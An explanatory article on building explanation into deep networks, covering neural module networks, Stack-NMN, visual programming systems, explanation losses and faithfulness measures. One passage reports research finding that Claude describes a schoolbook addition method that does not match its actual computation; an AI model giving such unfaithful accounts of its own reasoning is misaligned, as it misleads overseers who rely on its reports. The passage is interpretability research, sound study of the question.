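# Building explanation into deep networks: modular structure, learned justification, and whether explanation losses improve accuracy

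## What does it mean to build explanation into a deep network?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make a system's decisions understandable to the people who use or build it. Many of its methods study a finished system from outside. A smaller body of work changes the system or its training so that it produces an explanation along with the decision. Researchers have tried two main ways of doing this for deep networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and language models. Modularity means assembling the network from parts that each have a job a person can name, such as finding an object in a picture. Justification means training a network to give reasons for a decision, in words or by pointing at part of an image. Trevor Darrell, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, presented both approaches in a 2018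 lecture. Darrell also claimed that a network that learns to explain itself may get more answers right.

### Networks, losses and why the result is hard to read

A deep network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, the pixel values of an image), multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. One entry in such a list is called a unit, or neuron. Gunning's (2017) slides for the US defence research agency DARPA, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe an image network in the usual way, with units in the first layer responding to simple shapes, later units to more complex structures, and units in the last layers to abstract concepts.

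Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. For a network that sorts images into classes, the standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If an image shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.93, the loss is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "cat" only 0.10, the loss is about 2.3. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many thousands of examples.

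Engineers can also give the training a second goal by adding an auxiliary loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The number λ sets how much the added term counts. Training is ordinary when λ = 0. If λ is very large, training may reduce the added term at the expense of the task. When the added term rewards explanations that match a human-supplied reason or a rule, it is called an explanation loss, and λ is the explanation weight. A human-supplied reason is called a rationale, and it may be a region someone has marked in an image or a few words on why the label is right. The added term leads training to different weights, which may perform the task better or worse, and we cannot tell which from the formula alone.

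A trained network is hard to read because a loss on its answers doesn't constrain how it computes them. Early AI systems worked by explicit logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, which served as the raw material for explanations. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that those explanations fell short of what users needed and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. An engineer can also print every multiplication in a trained network, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point about language models, whose strategies are encoded in billions of computations per word and are opaque even to their developers. With Anthropic's tools, a person needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of some tens of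 words, and the tools captured only a fraction of it.

### DARPA's programme and its graph

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017 under David Gunning and scheduled it to run until 2021. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged items to pursue or an operator trying to find out why an autonomous vehicle turned around. So the evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe was to test people using the systems with full, partial or no explanations, and compare them with people using a conventional system that could not explain itself. The programme also aimed to preserve accuracy. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme page gives the goal as producing more explainable models "while maintaining a high level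 of learning performance".

Gunning and Aha list three strategies. *Deep explanation* modifies deep networks to learn more explainable features or to include a component that generates explanations. The *interpretable models* strategy uses other learning techniques that are more structured from the start, such as lists of probabilistic rules. *Model induction* treats any model as a black box, experiments with its inputs, and uses the outputs to infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. Modularity and justification, as Darrell's group pursued them, are both forms of deep explanation.

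A graph that became well known lay behind these strategies. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) plotted prediction accuracy against explainability for families of learning techniques. Deep learning had the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability, decision trees had the reverse, and the other techniques fell in between. The briefing marked explainability as "notional", and the whole graph was a sketch with no underlying dataset and no units on either axis.

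Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off a myth as a general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin questioned what experiment could have produced such a graph, since comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair. Rudin's counterexample was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much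 harder to define. The criticism therefore gives good reason to reject the graph as evidence, but it doesn't show how to measure the trade-off on images.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two studies that measured the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In one, on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, opaque combinations of models beat decision trees and decision lists, but by a limited margin. The other, on real-world policy problems, found no direct trade-off. Surveys still show accuracy falling as interpretability rises, including the recent *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). All of this work compares different kinds of model. It leaves open what happens to a single deep network when its builders change its structure or its loss to make it explain itself, which is the question Darrell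 took up.

### Darrell's two routes and the inverted curve

Darrell summed up the Berkeley position in *Towards Adaptive and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as "The solution to Interpretable Deep Learning is more Deep Learning". The lecture proposed two approaches, modularity and justification. For modularity, the group used the neural module network, which assembles a new network from small parts for each question. For justification, they trained models to write sentences about a decision or to point at the evidence for it. Gunning described the same plan to a defence-electronics magazine in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*. He said researchers could train a library of smaller, labelled networks, or train one network to decide and a second to explain how the first arrived at its answer.

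Darrell also distinguished introspective models, which expose something of the actual computation, from after-the-fact ones, which he calls "post-hoc rationalization" or "story-telling" models in his slides. Justification belongs to the second group. The distinction goes back to *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), a paper on naming bird species by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, including Darrell. An introspective explanation there would be "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is a set of weights that responds to one visual pattern. A justification would say that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to work on justifications because people who know nothing about computer vision can use them, but such justifications don't guarantee that the red eyes determined the classifier's decision.

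In practice, one system can be both introspective and justifying. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a model that answers a question about an image, writes a sentence to support the answer, and displays two attention maps, one for the answer and one for the sentence. Attention is a set of weights that the network computes for each input and that controls how much each region or word contributes to the next step. The paper counts the system as introspective as well as justifying because the answer's map helps produce the answer.

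Darrell then addressed accuracy, adding a curve labeled "Tomorrow with DeepXAI" to DARPA's graph and proposing to "invert the curve", so that performance would rise with explainability. Darrell offered a hypothesis to test, that deep models "may perform better when augmented with XAI losses". The new curve was a sketch, like DARPA's, and the axis was still labeled "notional".

Darrell put it more firmly in a 2020 interview with CVPR Daily, the magazine of a large computer-vision conference, saying that the Berkeley group had stopped thinking of explanation as a way to make people trust a system, because adding explanations could make the system much more accurate. Darrell described explanations as "almost another modality or stream of observations or supervision" and compared this to school, where teachers use stories as well as examples and ask pupils to show their work, though Darrell allowed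 that this was perhaps a little over-simplified.

The analogy conflates two possible sources of improvement that an experimenter would want to separate. A rationale contains information that a label lacks. For an image labeled "western grebe", for example, the rationale adds that the eye is the place to look. A network might well improve because it receives this extra information. The benefit of showing one's work, however, would have to come from the act of explaining.

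By the programme's last year, DARPA was presenting the accuracy claim as a result. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by Turek, a later manager of the programme, includes a slide headed "XAI can improve ML performance". The evidence given is Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique that compares the evidence behind each of a classifier's first guesses with the evidence seen in training, and corrects the guess if they disagree. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, which are real gains on hard, fine-grained classes. But Guided Zoom, as Turek describes it, checks predictions, and the slide mentions no explanation loss. The result supports the view that tools from explanation research can raise accuracy, which is a weaker claim than Darrell's hypothesis about training. In Turek's summary of the programme's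 user studies, which had some 12,700 participants, "performance" instead means how well people did at a task with the system's help. Explanations helped them only if the task was hard enough for people to need them.

### True explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness, which Rudin and some others call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to decide. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person would give or expect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output. Faithfulness is much harder to check than plausibility because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on differing assumptions.

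When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude answers 95. When asked how, it describes the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. Claude's explanation is plausible but, on this evidence, unfaithful. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating what people write, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. This bears on any attempt to train explanations. An explanation loss that compares the model's output with a human rationale rewards agreement with people, which is plausibility, and may or may not also make the explanation faithful.

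Rudin holds that a separate explanation can never be wholly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. That is right about explanations meant to stand in for an entire model, but a statement about one decision can be incomplete and still true. Incompleteness is still a problem, though, and Rudin illustrates it with attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input influenced the output. (Those that highlight regions of an image are often called saliency maps.) Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Maps like these show where the evidence lay but not how the network used it.

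An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation of how the model went wrong. That explanation may seem absurd to people and still be what an engineer needs.

### Two kinds of test

Gunning told AFCEA's magazine about one such absurdity, a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it relied on the snow in a picture to call an animal a wolf. Snow appeared in all of the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. It was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

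An in-distribution test uses new data drawn in the same way as the training data. Here that would mean more wolves in snow and more huskies on grass, and the network would do very well. A shifted test uses data in which some relation from training has changed. A few huskies in snow would be enough to show that this network relies on the background. Accuracy can drop sharply even when nobody designed the test to fool the network. In an example from Darrell's lecture, a model trained on still images recognised a dog in only 37% of the frames of a video, which had lower resolution, motion blur and more varied poses.

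Adding an explanation loss that penalises reliance on the background takes away a cue that works well on the in-distribution test, so the score there may fall, while the score on huskies in snow goes up. Whether the loss "improved accuracy" would depend on which photographs the researchers tested on.

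## How does a neural module network answer a question?

The neural module network is the main example of modularity in Darrell's lecture. The Berkeley group built it for visual question answering, a task in which a system answers an ordinary-language question about a picture. For each question, the network assembles parts called modules, each with its own weights and a defined job, such as finding circles. The arrangement of modules for a question is called its layout.

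### One question, step by step

Darrell's slides work through the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", which comes from SHAPES, a set of artificial pictures with coloured shapes on a 3×3 grid. Suppose one picture has a blue circle in the centre, a red triangle directly above it and a red square in the bottom left corner. The modules pass each other attention maps, which here are grids of nine numbers, one for each cell. A high number means a module has located its target in that cell. The table uses invented values.

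| Row of the grid | Circle | Above the circle | Red | Red and above the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1  0.0  0.1 | 0.0  0.9  0.1 | 0.1  0.8  0.0 | 0.0  0.8  0.0 |
| Middle | 0.0  0.9  0.1 | 0.1  0.0  0.0 | 0.0  0.1  0.1 | 0.0  0.0  0.0 |
| Bottom | 0.1  0.0  0.0 | 0.0  0.0  0.0 | 0.9  0.0  0.1 | 0.0  0.0  0.0 |

A *find* module set to "circle" scans the picture and puts 0.9 in the central cell. A *relocate* module set to "above" takes that map and shifts its values up by one row, so the 0.9 moves to the top middle cell, where the triangle is. Separately, a *find* module set to "red" scans the picture and gives the triangle 0.8 and the square 0.9. An *and* module then goes through the "above" map and the "red" map cell by cell and keeps the smaller number:

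combined value = min(above, red)

Only the top middle cell is high in both maps, so its combined value is min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. The red square isn't above the circle, so its cell gets min(0.0, 0.9) = 0. An *exist* module then turns the combined map into probabilities for "yes" and "no". One cell has a high value, so the answer is yes.

If the triangle were green, the "red" map would have perhaps 0.1 in the top middle cell. The minimum would then be 0.1 and the answer would be no, even though the picture would still contain a circle and a red shape. A network that only registered whether "red" and "circle" were present would wrongly answer yes.

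The maps also serve as an introspective explanation, in Darrell's sense, because each module computes its output from the same maps a person can inspect. If the system wrongly answered "no", an engineer could check whether it had missed the circle, shifted the map to the wrong place or failed to pick out red.

### Layouts from a parser

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, took their layouts from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words in a sentence. Their system uses the parse to turn "is there a circle next to a square" into the expression is(circle, next-to(square)). Fixed rules then convert the expression into a network. Words with nothing nested inside them, like "circle", become finding modules. The outermost word becomes a module that gives the answer, and the words in between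 become modules that shift one map or combine two.

Training uses only pictures, questions and correct answers. Nobody tells the "circle" module what a circle looks like, and it doesn't start out as a circle detector. The training program adjusts the weights θ of all the modules together to maximise, over the training examples,

Σ log p(answer | picture, layout; θ)

which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The modules specialise because different layouts share them. The "circle" module in "Is there a red shape above a circle?" has the same weights as the one in "What color is the shape right of a circle?", so training favours weights that help with both questions, and weights that find circles do. In this first version even the *and* module had to learn its job, and the fixed minimum came later. The names are only labels for what the designers expect each module to learn, and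 other researchers have since tested whether the modules live up to them.

On SHAPES, the network answered 90.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A conventional network got 65.3%, hardly better than the 63.0% scored by always giving the more common answer. The modular network also worked on longer questions than those it was trained on, correctly answering 89.7% of the questions that need six modules after training without any of them.

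The modules had more difficulty with photographs. On VQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote about photographs, they scored 42.7% on their own, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore had reason to add a second network, which takes the whole question as input and can predict from it, for instance, that a bear is brown. A weighted average of the two predictions scored 54.8%, slightly above the previous best of 53.7%. But the second network's contribution doesn't appear in the layout or the maps, so on photographs the explanation covered only part of what produced the answer.

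The parser also made mistakes. It reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), and no arrangement of modules could recover the question from that.

### Learning the layout

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced the parser with a recurrent network, which reads or writes a sequence one item at a time. It reads the question and writes the layout as a list of modules in the order in which they run. For the question about the red shape, the list would be *find*, *relocate*, *find*, *and*, *exist*. The probability of a layout l for a question q is the product of the probabilities of its modules, each of which depends on the modules before it:

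p(l | q) = p(m₁ | q) × p(m₂ | m₁, q) × p(m₃ | m₁, m₂, q) × …

They also reduced the number of modules. The 2015 system had 1,995 of them for photographs, including a separate finder for each kind of object. The new system has one *find* module for everything, and it takes the word as an input:

attention map = conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ Wt)

x stands for the picture's features, and t for a weighted average of the vectors for the question's words. W is a matrix of learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and conv₁ and conv₂ are small layers that the network applies at every position in the picture. If nearly all the weight in t is on "circle", the map should be high where there are circles.

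Ordinary training can't learn the layouts, because it relies on measuring how a small change in each weight affects the loss. A layout either contains a module or doesn't, so there is no small change to measure. Hu and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, which tries out choices and makes the successful ones more likely. The system draws a layout at random from p(l | q), runs the resulting network and measures the loss L on its answer. Training then moves the weights in the direction opposite to

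(L − b) ∇ log p(l | q) + ∇L

where ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase and b is a running average of recent losses. If a layout gives a lower loss than usual, L − b is negative and the layout becomes more probable. A layout with a higher loss than usual becomes less probable. The ∇L term trains the modules themselves in the ordinary way.

Training is difficult because the system has to learn the layouts and the modules at the same time. A good layout gives bad answers if its modules are untrained, so at first the loss doesn't reliably show which layouts are good. Hu and colleagues therefore first trained the system to copy expert layouts, which they produced with hand-written rules, and then let it search for better ones.

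They tested the system on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, with automatically generated questions such as "How many other things are of the same size as the green matte ball?" After copying the expert layouts, the system scored 78.9%. The search raised this to 83.7%, with the largest gain on colour comparisons (from 52.5% to 82.8%), so the expert layouts were not the best possible. Without expert layouts, the system reached only 69.0%, about the same as the 68.5% of an earlier attention network with no modules.

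### Running every module at once

Stack-NMN, which Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) presented in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, does without reinforcement learning. Instead of choosing one module at each step, it runs all of them and averages the results. A controller network gives each module m a score sₘ, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

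wₘ = exp(sₘ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

These weights change smoothly, so ordinary training can adjust them.

The system keeps its attention maps on a stack, a pile in which a module can take or add a map only at the top. For the question about the red shape, *Find* would put the circle map on the stack. *Transform*, this version's name for *relocate*, would take it off and put back the shifted map. A second *Find* would add the red map on top, *And* would replace the two maps with their minimum, and *Answer* would take that last map and give the answer. In fact every module runs at every step on its own copy of the stack, and the system then averages the copies:

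new stack = Σₘ wₘ × (stack after running module m)

If *Find* has a weight of 0.9 and *And* has a weight of 0.1, the new stack is 0.9 times *Find*'s result plus 0.1 times *And*'s. The answer scores are a weighted sum of the same kind, taken over all the steps.

At each step, the trained network puts on average over 98% of the weight on one of its nine modules, or over 99.99% if it was trained with expert layouts. An even mixture would be unreadable. When Hu and colleagues forced the network to use only the top module at each step, its accuracy on CLEVR fell by less than four points. So a display that names one module per step leaves out a little of the computation.

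"Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks" compares Stack-NMN with the earlier end-to-end network, two other modular systems (PG+EE and TbD), and MAC, by Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning. MAC also works in steps with attention, but it repeats one general-purpose unit at every step.

| System | CLEVR accuracy with expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end module network | 83.7% | 69.0% |
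| PG+EE | 96.9% | training failed |
| TbD | 99.1% | not possible |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| MAC (not modular) | not applicable | 98.9% |

Hu and colleagues read Stack-NMN's lower accuracy than MAC's as a sign of a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability. TbD complicates this reading because it is modular and did slightly better than MAC. But it needed expert layouts, and finer ones than Stack-NMN uses, with separate modules for finding a shape and finding a colour. On CLEVR, a modular network could therefore match the best general one if people told it how to break up each question. On photographs, expert layouts made no real difference to Stack-NMN, which scored 64.0% with them and 64.1% without them on VQA v2.

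### What people could tell from the layouts

Hu and colleagues point out in the Stack-NMN paper that earlier papers had called modular networks interpretable without testing this on people. They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one, workers saw the attention maps and highlighted words for each step of 200 examples per model, and rated how clear the reasoning was from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, the researchers hid the model's answer and asked workers whether it was right. The model had answered half of the 200 examples correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

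| Model | Average clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% |
| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% |

Workers found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. This may be partly because MAC always takes 12 steps, while Stack-NMN takes fewer on average. Oddly, people were worst at predicting the failures of the version with the clearest steps.

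Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on expert layouts learns to imitate them, so it may produce an intuitive layout while solving the problem in some other way. Without expert layouts, training favors a layout only if it helps the network answer the question. If they are right, supervising the layouts made the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

The sample is too small to establish a real difference between 62.5% and 54.5%, a gap of 16 judgements out of 200. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +18 points, which includes zero. The lead over MAC is even less certain, with an interval of −4 to +16 points. A study would need roughly 600 judgements per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points. The gap could also arise because the version with expert layouts makes half as many mistakes (3.5%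 of questions against 7%), and those that remain may be harder to spot.

In the experiment, people who saw the layouts Stack-NMN had learned for itself could predict its failures better than chance, but they were still wrong on three of every eight examples.

### New combinations of familiar things

Modular networks may be more accurate because they can reuse what they have learned. A network that has learned to find violins and cars, and to apply the relation "under", should be able to answer "is there a violin under the car" even if that question never appeared in training. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures of scattered letters and digits and yes-or-no questions like "Is there a letter A left of a letter B?" With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version of the test, the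 training questions paired each left-hand character with only one right-hand character, and the networks then had to answer questions about all the other pairs. This is a shifted test because a network can do well in training by learning which characters go together, but that doesn't help with the new pairs.

The researchers built modular networks from three modules of identical design and varied only how they were connected. In the tree layout, one module handles the first character, another handles the second, and the last combines their outputs to judge the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next. On the hardest test, the tree was almost perfect, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC, a general network, got 13.7% of the questions wrong on average, though 3 of its 15 training runs made almost no errors. FiLM, another general network, got 34.7%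 wrong. When training covered all the pairs, the chain learned the task easily and MAC and FiLM had error rates below 1%, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed the tree's advantage.

That advantage depended on people already knowing the right structure. Bahdanau and colleagues also let the network choose between tree and chain during training. If it began with a 10% probability of using the tree, it stuck with the chain on the hardest version and got 32% or 48% of the questions wrong, depending on the type of module. If it began at 90%, it got fewer than 1% wrong. They then kept the tree fixed and let each module learn which word to attend to, as in the 2017 end-to-end network. The error rate was 27% on the hardest version, but fell to 3% when each character had two partners in training and to 0.2% when it had 18.

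This comparison is better evidence for a link between modular structure and accuracy than anything from CLEVR, because it holds the modules constant. But the evidence applies only when someone supplies the right layout or the training data are varied enough to reveal it. The questions were also only three words long, which made the right layout easy for the researchers to identify.

### When language models write the layout

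Large language models offered another source of layouts. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) traces the newer systems directly back to neural module networks. In VisProg, which Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi published in 2023, the language model GPT-3 sees some example programs and then writes one for the new question. Each line calls an existing vision model, an image-processing routine or a Python function, as *From Structure to Synergy* (2026) describes, and later lines can use the result. ViperGPT, from the same year, has a language model write ordinary Python. Neither system needs any training for the task. For the question about the red shape, a program in this style might be

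```
circles = image.find("circle")
red_shapes = [s for s in image.find("shape") if s.has_colour("red")]
return any(r.y > c.y for r in red_shapes for c in circles)
```

where y is an object's height in the picture. The code makes explicit what "above" means. A red shape counts if it is anywhere higher than a circle, even far off to one side, whereas the *relocate* module in the worked example shifted attention only to the cell directly above. Anyone who reads Python can see this and change it. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) goes as far as to treat the program itself as the explanation. It is an explanation of how the parts fit together, though. The function `find` is still a deep network, and the program doesn't show how it recognises a circle.

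Early claims that such programs also improved accuracy turned out to be fragile. ViperGPT includes BLIP-2, a network that can answer questions about pictures by itself. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) compared ViperGPT's published scores on two benchmarks with their own run of BLIP-2. ViperGPT led by an average of 8.7 points, or about 4.7 points against BLIP-2's published scores. But ViperGPT's creators had picked a different set of modules for each benchmark. When the researchers gave ViperGPT the same full set for both, it scored 0.8 points below their run of BLIP-2. When they removed every module except BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 95% of its score on questions with free-form answers, so most of its accuracy on those questions came from a single end-to-end network.

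Better components don't necessarily make the whole program more accurate either. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports that putting newer vision models into a VisProg-style system did not by itself improve results on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Further training with the paper's proposed method raised accuracy from 56.2% to 58.8%.

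End-to-end models have meanwhile improved a great deal. Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, trained a small language model to write programs and tuned the object detector that the programs call. On Omni3D-Bench, a set of questions about sizes and distances in three dimensions, their system VALOR scored 44.0%, against 17.8% for VisProg and 25.5% for ViperGPT. GPT-5-mini, answering directly from the image, scored 40.9%. On the other seven benchmarks, GPT-5-mini beat VALOR by 4 to 18 points. GPT-5-mini was released after the benchmarks, so its training data may have included some of the questions. VALOR also calls GPT-5-mini to answer questions about individual objects.

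Programs do best where a question needs exact logic or measurement. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) reports 93.8% on questions about sets of objects, against 38.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best end-to-end model in its comparison. The gap is weak evidence about visual questions in general, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B is well behind current models and the benchmark suits programs especially well.

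Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialClaw*, made a fairer comparison by giving one model, Gemma 4 31B, the same tools in different ways. Averaged over 20 benchmarks of spatial reasoning, the results were:

| How the model worked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No tools | 53.4% |
| One complete program, written in advance | 55.2% |
| Calls to predefined tools | 56.7% |
| Code written and run one step at a time | 59.9% |

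Like a neural module network's layout, a program written in advance fixes the whole plan before any module runs. Using such a program raised the score by less than two points. pySpatial, an existing system of that kind, scored 47.8% with the same model, which is lower than the model's score without tools. The step-by-step version can check an intermediate result and try again if the detector has outlined the wrong object. In another test with a smaller model, writing code without vision tools added 2.7 points, and the vision tools added another 5.5.

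Many current systems use tools in this more flexible way, and the benefit depends on the model. In *OpenVisTool* (2026), tools added 7.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 14.5 for Kimi K2.6, but smaller open models gained little or got worse unless they had trained with the tools. In *$R^2$* (2026), tools raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by about six points but made it worse on some of the questions. Some systems no longer use a fixed set of modules. In *PyVision* (2025), the model writes new tools for each question, so an engineer has no standing list of named parts to check.

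A readable program may also have little to do with the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that write and run code while they reason about a picture. At least one of two versions without tools also solved 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme did. Counting a success from either version makes the overlap larger, and both agents are small by current standards. Still, the code often did no useful work. When asked what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of, one agent wrote a program that only reloaded and displayed the photograph, and then answered. A model without tools answered the question correctly on its first try.

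## Do the named parts do what their names say?

A neural module network can reach the right answer even if one of its modules does the wrong job. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that has to judge whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture with two dogs, only one of them black. The layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the numbers:

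equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The network correctly answers "false". But its *find* module misses one of the dogs because it selects only black dogs, which is what *filter* is supposed to do. If the other modules had worked as named, both counts would have been one and the answer would have been "true". So at least one later module must also not have worked as named, and the errors cancelled out.

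### How one module absorbs another's work

Training on answers alone can't ensure that modules do what their names say. Suppose the question asks how many black dogs are in a picture of one black dog and one brown dog. In the intended solution, *find* selects both dogs, *filter* drops the brown one and *count* gives one. But if *find* selects only the black dog and *filter* passes its input along unchanged, *count* still gives one. The loss is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the intended solution.

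Sharing modules between questions should help keep them true to their names, since a *find* module that skips brown dogs when given "dogs" would fail on "How many dogs are there?" But this works only if the module receives the word "dogs" without information about the rest of the sentence. Subramanian and colleagues built their network on LXMERT, a pretrained network that processes a whole sentence together with the picture, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. The vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can therefore encode the colour, and *find* can select only black dogs for that phrase while still selecting all dogs in other sentences. In another of their examples, *find* given "llamas" selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating.

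### Comparing modules with human annotations

Subramanian and colleagues defined module-wise faithfulness as how well each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. For images they used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. In the network, an object detector proposes boxes and each module gives every proposed box a probability. A module selects a box if the probability is above 0.5, and the selection is correct if the area it shares with an expert's box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The scores are then

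precision = correct selected boxes / all selected boxes

recall = expert boxes matched by a selected box / all expert boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are two dogs and *find* selects only the black one, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The researchers supplied correct layouts, so a parser's mistakes couldn't lower the scores. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

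For text they used DROP, a dataset of questions about passages. Here a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and a person marks the spans (stretches of text) that it should pick out. The score is a form of cross-entropy, and lower is better:

score = −Σᵢ log(total probability on the words of span i)

If the person marked two touchdowns and the module puts 0.4 on each, the score is 1.8. If it puts 0.79 on one and 0.01 on the other, the score is 4.8.

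Neither measure distinguishes a module that does the wrong job from one that does the right job badly. In the most faithful network, the *find* module scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data. Whatever the cause, a low score means that the module's name describes its output poorly.

### Three ways to count

The design of the *count* module affects all the other modules, because *count* sits near the end of every NLVR2 layout and the training signal reaches *find* and *filter* through it. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs.

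Layer-count multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, sums the results and passes the total through a small network that outputs a number. Because it has access to the features, it can learn to recognise the dogs itself, in which case it hardly matters what *find* selects. In one example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and Layer-count still output the correct count, three.

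Sum-count adds up the probabilities, Σpᵢ. It has no weights to train, so if the total is too low, the loss can fall only if the earlier modules raise their probabilities. This gives those modules a clear training signal, but Sum-count counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. Graph-count doesn't use the visual features either, but it learns, with fewer than 300 weights, to merge overlapping boxes and disregard unlikely ones.

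| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words isolated | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, modules supervised | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

"Words isolated" means the researchers blanked out every word a module wasn't attending to, so that the representation of "dogs" could no longer include information about "black". "Modules supervised" means they first trained *find* and *filter* on another dataset, GQA, whose annotations show which boxes contain the object. They added a loss of −log p for each box that contains it and −log(1 − p) for each box that doesn't.

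This supervision made the modules more faithful without lowering accuracy, and when the words were isolated it raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The most faithful network is 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count because the simpler counter and the isolated words restrict what the modules can use. Its faithfulness score is 0.47, only about half the maximum of 0.89.

On DROP, the researchers supervised only the modules that find numbers and dates, using simple rules to produce the targets. The overall faithfulness score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the network's answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The ordinary *find* module, which they had not supervised, also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6.

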